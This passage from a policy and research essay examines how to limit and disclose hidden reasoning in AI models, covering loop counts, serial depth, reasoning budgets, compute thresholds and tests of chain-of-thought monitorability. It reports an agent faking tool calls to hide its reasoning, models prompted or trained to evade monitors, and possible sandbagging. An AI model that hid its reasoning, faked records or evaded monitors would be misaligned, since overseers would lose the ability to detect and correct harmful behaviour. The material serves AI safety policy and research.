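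Other limits exist only in the serving configuration, the settings of the software that runs the model for users. A company can change these settings quickly, and could change them only for its own staff. Customers might notice a change in speed, since going from two loops to four in Koi-4B makes each token take about 50% longer. But heavy traffic can also slow a model, and faster chips could hide the extra loops.

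A better outside check would be to give the model the same kind of private problems every month, with written reasoning turned off. A sudden improvement would show that something had changed, though not whether it was the loop count or the weights. Neither check covers models that only employees can use. For those, an auditor would need server logs of each request's loop count and some way to confirm that the logs were complete.

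A limit can also be just a promise, which may cover future models. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept its promise so far, but not whether it will continue to. Pachocki's statement gave them even less assurance, because it covered only current models.

### Disclosing depth

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes that AI companies publish regular reports on the opaque serial depth of their models and that outsiders verify the figures. The nonprofit developed NLS depth to support this proposal.

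The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only for research. Redwood argues for including prototypes because a company can abandon a hard-to-monitor design more easily at that stage. It also wants companies to disclose roughly how much research compute and how many researchers they devote to such designs.

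A model with an adjustable loop count can run at more than one depth. Redwood Research considers the maximum depth a company uses in practice the most important figure, but says the maximum at which the model could readily run and perform well would also be informative. If a company deploys a model with two loops but it works even better with eight, the first figure would reflect two loops and the second eight, which would answer Greenblatt's question about the dial.

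Outsiders could verify a limit without seeing the model's design. Redwood Research suggests that interviews with employees could be enough if staff also had a way to report false statements to the verifier. The company would publish its method and apply it to open models, so others could compare the results.

Depth doesn't measure how well a model uses its hidden computation, so Redwood proposes another measure based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A company would calculate one index for the model's normal performance and another for its performance without a chain of thought. Suppose a 10-point rise in the normal index used to come with a 5-point rise in the other. If a new design adds 10 points to the normal index but 15 to the other, it has increased hidden reasoning disproportionately. The company would again have a third party verify the result.

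Redwood also wants third parties to review the evidence on monitorability about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design greatly increases depth. In one proposed test, a model does an ordinary task while secretly attempting a harmful one, and a monitor tries to catch it. Testers would begin with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and then train the model to evade the monitor. The training matters because a model could deliberately do badly when it is only prompted.

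Finally, each company would publish a policy stating which designs it thinks could greatly increase hidden reasoning, and what evidence would persuade it that such a design was still easy to monitor. Redwood leaves this standard to each company, but a company that wanted to raise its limit would have to meet the standard it had set beforehand.

### Declaring a reasoning budget

Limits on written reasoning need a different kind of disclosure. In *The Inference Gap* (ICML 2026), Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. For high-risk uses, they would also keep full reasoning traces, which auditors could see on request. Auditors would check the declared budget against signed technical specifications and usage logs.

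A developer that tests a model at the declared maximum has a clear rule for raising it, because any increase requires new tests. But a limit on each call doesn't limit the total for a task. An agent that makes 500 calls of up to 64,000 tokens each can use 32 million tokens. The declaration should therefore also give the maximum for a whole task and, for a looped model, the loop count.

Trace logging has a similar gap, because even a complete record of the text leaves out the reasoning a model does between tokens. Caparelli Piochi would require developers to disclose hidden reasoning and any training that could make the written reasoning less faithful, but acknowledges that faithfulness is an unsolved problem. The faked tool calls at Hugging Face show why a system outside the agent's control has to record the traces, since the agent might otherwise alter the evidence.

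The declaration works only when the developer runs the model, because someone who downloads an open model can use any budget. Under the proposal, developers of open models would instead disclose the information in the model's documentation.

### Why training-compute thresholds miss some capability

Existing legal thresholds mostly count the operations used in training. The EU's AI Act applies its stricter tier to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶. Caparelli Piochi argues that such thresholds miss the capability a model gains from reasoning for longer. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

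Looping could widen this gap. A threshold covers all the operations in training, so training at eight loops counts towards it in full. A developer that trained mostly at two loops and then served the model at eight would use much less of its allowance.

Toby Ord has warned that enough inference compute could make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at MIRI, tested this idea against benchmark data. Portilla estimated that each tenfold saving in training compute requires about 25 times the inference compute, so Ord's example would require about 16,000 times as much. Scores levelled off with longer reasoning in every period Portilla examined, and models with more training compute did better at any given token budget.

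Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still useful, but that regulators should allow for gains at inference. The exchange rate between training and inference compute is less certain than it looks. In Portilla's example from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model with less training needs 1.6 million tokens to match one that needs 111,300, which is about 14 times as many, not 25. The evidence that gains level off also comes mainly from question-answering tests, while AISI found that success on long cyber tasks kept rising up to 50 million tokens.

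Ord also describes how a developer can use inference to build a better model, by having one model reason at length and then training a new model of similar size on the results. Portilla found that the cost of running a standard set of tests was falling by a factor of about 73 a year, which makes such training data cheaper to produce. Portilla's data couldn't show whether companies were repeating this process.

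A legal limit on inference would need its own scale, in tokens or compute per task. Regulators couldn't fix the problem by adding inference compute to the current totals, because a single task would barely change them. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, with roughly two operations for each, so the 32-million-token task would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a millionth of the compute used to train the model.

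### Secrecy, cost and ways around the rules

Companies may object that these disclosures would give away trade secrets. Redwood Research accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies it. A single depth figure reveals little, since very different designs can have the same depth. Reasoning traces are more sensitive, because they can contain customers' data as well as the developer's methods. Showing them only to auditors would reduce this risk.

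The cost depends on what a company has to disclose. Redwood Research says that current consumer AI models can calculate a good bound on depth from a design's details. Dangerous-capability tests at the largest budgets can cost tens of thousands of dollars per model, and serious attempts to train a model to evade monitors also take researchers' time. A company could report depth for every model and run the expensive tests only for large increases in depth or budget.

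A published measure also gives companies a reason to find ways around it. Redwood Research's definition rules out using ordinary words as a code for internal vectors. But a company could still train a shallow model to imitate a deep one, then report only the shallow model's depth. Redwood recommends disclosing such training, because the shallow model might inherit some of the deep one's dangers.

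Competitors who refuse to take part are a harder problem. Although anyone can inspect an open model's depth, nobody can control how many loops its users run. A company that limits its closed models may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Disclosure would at least let companies see whether rivals keep to similar limits.

The closest thing to a shared rule comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long sequential reasoning until other methods offer similar insight. The brief sets no maximum depth, and a developer could use looping and argue that the gain in capability meant all else was not equal.

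According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the three companies also hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. It could agree on a method for reporting depth, but it couldn't bind companies that didn't join.

### OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched a pledge by Anthropic to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the pledge, because the projects are brief and the evaluators' access is limited. None of the four is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

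Apollo's project is the most relevant to hidden reasoning. Six people will spend four months testing several claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower project than it had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

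OpenAI's stated terms allow assessors to use source code and model checkpoints when a project needs them. With that access, an assessor could calculate depth and test higher loop counts, but OpenAI has announced neither task. The publication terms would also restrict the kind of verification Redwood suggests. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

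OpenAI says these assessments complement its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case could make a depth limit more binding than a promise alone. If the case depended on a monitor reading the model's reasoning, OpenAI would have to revise it before raising the loop count. Outsiders could judge such a case better if OpenAI published a numerical limit on the decline in monitoring it would accept.

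### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Understanding AI reports that the company gave them different reasons. Korbak said a manager told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He was METR's main technical contact. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company information, which he denied. Wang said she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes.

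The researchers think their work on monitorability played a part in their dismissals. Balesni said the three had been pushing for industry-wide commitments to preserve it. In an open letter published on 8 October, they wrote that OpenAI and its competitors should not pursue developments that further reduce monitorability while they still rely on it for safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside assessors. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being The Information's source for its article on Astra's design.

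OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. But it agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment, including its own.

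Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make it harder to verify a limit through interviews and whistleblowing. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers fear colleagues have become less willing to speak freely. Employees who don't know what they may tell an assessor are likely to say less. A written rule that protects employees who answer questions about depth and loop counts, and specifies which other information to keep private, would help.

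### Laws and joint commitments

As of early December 2026, no law or joint commitment appears to limit hidden reasoning. This is less certain for state and EU rules than for federal bills, because the details of those rules could affect hidden reasoning without getting much news coverage.

The federal proposals take other approaches. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would require audits of AI developers and let the government license independent assessors. Those assessors could check a depth limit, but someone would still have to set one. The act would also let the commerce secretary restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill would require companies to be able to shut their models down.

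Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) reports that senators have also proposed disclosure rules, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. A much stricter bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department could make a depth limit a condition of approval. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide reported on it in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

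Six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and stop the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The published milestones don't cover depth or readable reasoning, though an auditor could ask about both.

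Legal scholars have begun to treat unreadable reasoning as a problem in itself. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI which can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that models must not be made more capable at the expense of our ability to scrutinise them. State laws already require companies to report safety incidents, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that these laws don't specify what evidence a company has to keep. A company could therefore report an incident without having saved the reasoning that would help explain it.

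Congress may return to the subject in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate. It isn't yet clear what form new legislation would take, and states may act first.

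## Why no rule yet yields the right limit

A law or company policy that limited hidden reasoning would still need a number. A principled method for choosing one would weigh what a slightly higher cap gains against what it costs and how much danger it adds. A developer would raise the cap one unit at a time, where a unit might be a loop, a thousand tokens or an agent's step, as long as

benefit of the next unit > cost of the next unit + added risk

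The added risk is the increase in the chance of serious harm, multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a third loop improves a model's answers by an average of $0.02 per request and costs $0.01. Over a billion requests a year, the net gain is $10 million. If the harm would do $1 billion of damage, the third loop is worth running only if it raises the yearly chance of that harm by less than one percentage point. If the harm would do $100 billion of damage, the increase must be less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

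A developer can measure the benefit and the cost of longer reasoning, but no existing test can detect a small change in the chance of a rare, damaging event. For written reasoning, it is unclear whether more tokens raise or lower that chance, because they give a monitor more to read but also let a model complete longer attacks. Part of the damage would fall on people who neither built nor use the model, so a developer that counted only its own losses would set the cap too high.

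### The value of a computation

The part of the rule that weighs benefit against cost is more than fifty years old. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve a decision. Good wanted to use the idea in chess programs, which have to decide which sequences of moves to examine. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason, and the theory's central quantity is

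value of a computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

The improvement includes the benefit of any later computations that the first one makes worthwhile, and the cost includes the cost of running them. When no available computation has a positive value, the program stops and acts. *Learning to select computations* (2017) expresses this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence, in which the states are the program's beliefs and the actions are the computations it could run next.

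Hay and colleagues prove a bound that a developer could apply to a language model:

average number of computations under the best policy ≤ value of perfect information / cost of one computation

The value of perfect information is how much better the program would do on average if it always made the best choice. If a right answer is worth $1 and a model that answers immediately is right 70% of the time, perfect information is worth $0.30. At $0.01 per thousand tokens, the model should therefore write no more than 30,000 tokens on average.

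This bound covers only the average, and the best policy doesn't always limit the length of a single run. In one example from Hay and colleagues, a program chooses between an option that works half the time and an uncertain one that works either a third or two thirds of the time. It simulates the uncertain option until the evidence clearly favours one of those two rates. Successes and failures can keep balancing out, so a run has no maximum length, although very long runs are extremely unlikely.

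A maximum does exist if the uncertain option's success rate could equally be anything from 0 to 100%:

maximum number of simulations = λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

Here λ is the success rate of the known option and c is the penalty for running one simulation, in the same units. If the known option works half the time and the penalty is 0.1 percentage points of success, the maximum is 247 simulations. No one has proved anything similar for a language model. Most caps are deadlines or budgets that someone imposes without deriving them from the theory.

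The value of a computation is also hard to estimate. To find it exactly, a program has to consider every result the computation might have and every further computation that might sensibly follow. That can take more computation than the decision justifies, and deciding how long to spend on the estimate raises the same problem. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) calls the value computationally intractable in general, so programs have to approximate it.

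A common shortcut is to assume that the program can run only one more computation. A program that uses this shortcut never continues when it should stop, but it often stops too early. Suppose one plan is known to work 70% of the time, while another plan's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. One successful simulation of the uncertain plan raises its estimated success rate from 50% to about 67%, which is still below 70%. Because a single simulation can't change the choice, it looks worthless under this assumption.

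Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4 and change the choice. This happens a third of the time and improves the chance of success by five percentage points, so the average gain is about 1.7 points. The program needs 1.5 simulations on average, because it stops if the first one fails. Running the simulations is therefore worthwhile if the compute for each is valued at less than about 1.1 points.

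A test of whether one more loop helps can be wrong in the same way. The halting rule in *RecurTrace* avoids this error by checking, during training, whether any later loop would help. This also moves most of the computation needed for estimation into training, where the developer does it once.

Agents complicate this further because the theory assumes that computing only uses up resources. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies the theory to agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that a tool call can act on the outside world as well as return information. An agent's next step can therefore do harm before the agent has finished deciding.

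### The case that a method already exists

Developers already have most of a method for choosing a cap. A team could use about 20 small training runs to measure the value of a loop, use a scaling law to choose a loop count for its compute budget, and train a halting rule to skip loops that don't help. It could then plot accuracy against token budget and stop where another right answer takes more tokens than it is worth. Each step produces a number that another team could check. Some training rewards, such as ALP's, are simple versions of the value of computation.

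Astral Codex Ten assumes that OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra, and infers that OpenAI found the best balance between quality and the number of tokens at two to four loops.

The claim that no principled method exists is therefore too strong if the aim is only to get the best answers for the money. The scaling laws come from small models, but larger experiments could fix that.

However, every quantity in this procedure is a loss, an accuracy or a price. The scaling laws give the same loop count for a model that nobody monitors as for one whose safety depends on monitoring. The law that Prairie and colleagues fitted also gives a higher loop count as compute grows, and it has no term that limits hidden depth.

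An obvious repair is to subtract a charge for lost monitorability:

score = value of answers − cost of compute − ρ × loss of monitorability

Here ρ is the weight given to each unit of lost monitorability. If ρ is zero, the loop count is the same as before, and if it is high enough, no extra loop is worthwhile. No one seems to have justified a value in between.

Training a model directly on such a score could also backfire. Sheffield and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to look legible could make it less faithful, so the measured loss of monitorability might fall while the real loss grew. Using the score only to compare finished designs would be safer.

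A developer could avoid choosing ρ by fixing a maximum depth and looking for the best performance below it, but would then have to justify the maximum.

### Limits that people have proposed

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind devised ways to measure depth, as did Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, but neither group proposed a safe value. The Frontier Model Forum advises preferring designs that need a chain of thought, but it gives no number either. A few individuals have gone further.

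The most specific figure comes from *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, by the safety researcher Fabien Roger. Roger counts a model as relying mainly on text only if its information never goes through more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. Only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications count, at four per layer, so one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400. A model could run through GPT-3's layers 250 times between words and stay within the limit. Roger adds that if a neuron takes a millisecond to fire, a human brain can do 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds.

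Roger chose the figure to settle bets on a forecasting question, not to set a safety limit, and gave no argument that a model below it would be harmless. The model's words don't have to reflect its real reasoning. The comparison with the brain isn't reassuring either, since a person can think up a convincing lie in much less than 100 seconds.

The limit is also far above the depth of existing models. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, or about 104 of Roger's operations. Its NLS depth is 1,954, so one operation corresponds to about 19 NLS steps. At that rate, 100,000 operations equal about 1.9 million steps, more than 100 times the depth of any open model that reasons in a chain of thought.

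Geoffrey Irving takes nearly the opposite view, that a depth limit has to be very low to be much use. In a post quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he calls a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". The analysis takes him to mean hundreds of layers. One reason to believe this is that shallow circuits can do a great deal in parallel. Mathematicians can rarely prove that a problem needs hundreds of steps, so a limit of that size rules out little for certain.

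This argument is about what a circuit could compute, whereas a monitor has to deal with what a trained model does. By Irving's standard, an ordinary model with 100 layers may already be too deep, yet such models still write out their work on hard problems. Even Astra could not solve long maths problems without a monitor noticing. Irving's argument is a good reason not to treat a depth limit as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that reducing depth is useless. Irving also presents it as a guess and doesn't say how low "very low" is.

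In a short post, *Tentative claim*, Joey Yudelson estimated from a graph that recent models' time horizons were seven or eight doublings longer with a chain of thought than without one. Ward and colleagues had found that each doubling of the horizon without a chain of thought went with 1.3 times as many layers. Eight doublings would therefore take 1.3⁸, or about 8.2, times as many layers. A model that deep could complete tasks without a chain of thought that today's models can complete only with one, so monitoring the chain of thought would lose almost all its usefulness.

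Yudelson later decided that depth was the wrong measure. In the same study, each doubling also came with 4.2 times as many parameters, so eight doublings would take about 100,000 times as many (4.2⁸). Yudelson guessed that doubling the loop count is worth only as much as multiplying the parameters by 1.3 to 1.7. On that assumption, a model would need about 2³² loops, or four billion, before looping alone became worrying.

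The revised estimate is no better supported than the original. The figures of 1.3 and 4.2 describe the same models in two ways, and neither isolates the effect of loops. Switching from one to the other changes the answer from eight to four billion without any new data. The result also depends heavily on how much additional loops are assumed to help. If doubling the loops is equivalent to having 1.7 times the parameters, the worrying loop count is about three million, but if it is equivalent to 1.3 times, the count is about 15 trillion.

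Yudelson's stronger point is that the benefit of extra loops may run out quickly, in which case looping could never produce the equivalent of eight times the depth. A commenter on the post suggests a more concrete measure: whether a model can now do, without writing out its reasoning, tasks that used to need at least a given number of reasoning tokens. Ward and colleagues measured something close to this, the token horizon.

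Developers could also base a limit on precedent, as Pachocki did by comparing Astra with GPT-4. Another possible limit is 17,000 NLS steps, which no open model with a chain of thought exceeds. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep. Precedent is somewhat reassuring because monitors have had some success with models up to that depth. But it can't show how much deeper a model could safely be, and monitoring has become harder even when depth hasn't changed.

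The table applies these limits to the invented 100-layer model from earlier sections, which repeats 60 of its layers.

| Basis for the limit | Limit | Most loops allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Irving's argument | "Very low", with no number | Even one pass may be too deep |
| Deepest open models | 17,000 NLS steps | 2 |
| Yudelson's first estimate | Less than 8.2 times today's layers | 12 |
| Roger's definition | 100,000 heavy operations | 416 |
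| Yudelson's revised estimate | 100,000 times the effective parameters | About four billion |

### From a tolerated time horizon to a loop count

A developer could instead decide how much hidden reasoning to tolerate and work backwards. Suppose it accepts two doublings of the no-CoT time horizon. The depth limit is then

limit = today's depth × mⁿ

where m is how many times deeper a model must be to double its horizon, and n is the number of doublings the developer accepts. If m is 1.3, the limit is 1.3², or 1.69, times today's depth. If m is 1.6, which is an assumed alternative and not a measurement, the limit is 2.56 times today's depth.

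For the 100-layer model without loops, these limits are 169 and 256 layers. The number of loops these limits allow depends on whether a repeated layer counts as much as a new one. The last column uses the exponent of 0.46 that Schwethelm and colleagues estimated.

| Depth needed per doubling | Limit in layers | Loops allowed if repeated layers count fully | Loops allowed with an exponent of 0.46 |
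|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 169 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.6 times | 256 | 3 | 16 |

The same tolerance therefore allows anything from 2 to 16 loops. Because the exponent may understate how much loops help reasoning, a cautious developer would use the lower counts until someone measured the effect of loops on the horizon directly.

All four counts also depend on the choice of two doublings, which nobody has justified. Two doublings would raise GPT-5.5's horizon from about three minutes to about 12. Astra's horizon, which AISI measured at about 31 minutes on maths problems, would rise to about two hours. The same tolerance can therefore allow very different amounts of hidden reasoning.

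To justify a horizon, the developer would have to start from a particular harm. Suppose that planning an act of sabotage takes a skilled person two hours, and the developer wants the model to have at most a 1% chance of doing so without writing. The curve that Ward and colleagues used to relate success to task length gives

highest acceptable horizon = 120 minutes / 99^(1/k)

where k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 2, the horizon can be about 12 minutes, which happens to be two doublings above GPT-5.5's. If k is 1, it can be only 1.2 minutes, and GPT-5.5 is already over the limit. The developer would therefore need to know the slope of the curve for sabotage, as well as how long the planning takes. It would also have to decide whether 1% is low enough, since a widely used model could get millions of chances.

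### Evidence that would justify a number

Irving compares a loose depth limit to a company saying that it monitors the chain of thought but not giving the monitor's error rates. Measuring a monitor's error rates at several loop counts on the same model would provide some of the missing information.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) reports measurements of this kind on small Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run at four (the default), six and eight loops. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the right answer as a user's guess, and in the other three it included a condition that should affect the answer. A monitor then checked whether the model's chain of thought revealed that it had relied on this information. In the stress tests, the prompt told the model to hide the information's influence or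 evade a monitor.

The score takes into account that a model might have succeeded without the added information:

score = min(share of successes flagged / share of successes due to the information, 1)

If the information raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, at least half of the successes depend on it. A monitor that flags 30% of the successes therefore scores 0.6.

The smaller model became much harder to monitor on some tasks when the prompt told it to conceal the guess. When the number of loops rose from four to eight, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed no consistent fall. Changes in accuracy and text length did not fully explain the declines. In some examples, the model with more loops presented the user's guess as a check on its own work or did not mention it.

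Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with unlooped ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped ones were generally harder to monitor. The models were trained differently, so this comparison is less reliable than the one within Ouro. The finding gives some support to limiting total depth rather than loops specifically.

These results are not enough to set a cap for a frontier model. The Ouro models are far smaller, and six and eight loops are beyond their default, so a model trained to use eight might behave differently. The effect also varied so much between tasks that a developer would need to know which task most resembles a real attempt at sabotage. The score also ignores false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every response would score 100%.

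A developer that judged risk only by a model's final answers might conclude that extra loops reduce risk, while its monitor was losing information. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which Ouro's answers became safer with more loops, even beyond the number used in training. It notes that no one seems to have tested whether this safe behaviour survives changes to the vectors that pass between loops.

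A developer also needs harm thresholds, which specify how much hidden reasoning particular harmful acts require. Sheffield and colleagues give examples of acts that seem to need a lot of serial reasoning, such as secretly starting a copy of a model inside a company, or behaving well in training in order to gain power later. They don't estimate how many steps each act would take, and no one else appears to have published estimates.

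The thresholds may be lower than these examples suggest. After the Hugging Face attack, the analysis of Astra's architecture lowered its estimate of how much hidden reasoning a model needs to escape oversight. A model might need only enough to fake tool calls, and it could then use those calls to hide further reasoning.

Redwood Research suggests examining real cases of misbehaviour to find the largest steps of reasoning that the model left out of its text. This would show how much planning models already do without writing it down. Redwood also suggests training a model to hide some kinds of misbehaviour, then testing whether it can hide others. If this training made misbehaviour harder to catch in new situations, tests of a few known harms would underestimate the danger.

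Finally, a developer needs tests above the cap it intends to set. If it plans to allow three loops, tests at four, five and six would show whether the danger rises gradually or jumps just beyond the limit. AISI and others have published such tests for token budgets, well above the usual caps. The only public tests of monitoring above the default loop count are on small models such as Ouro. OpenAI does not appear to have published results for Astra above its normal depth.
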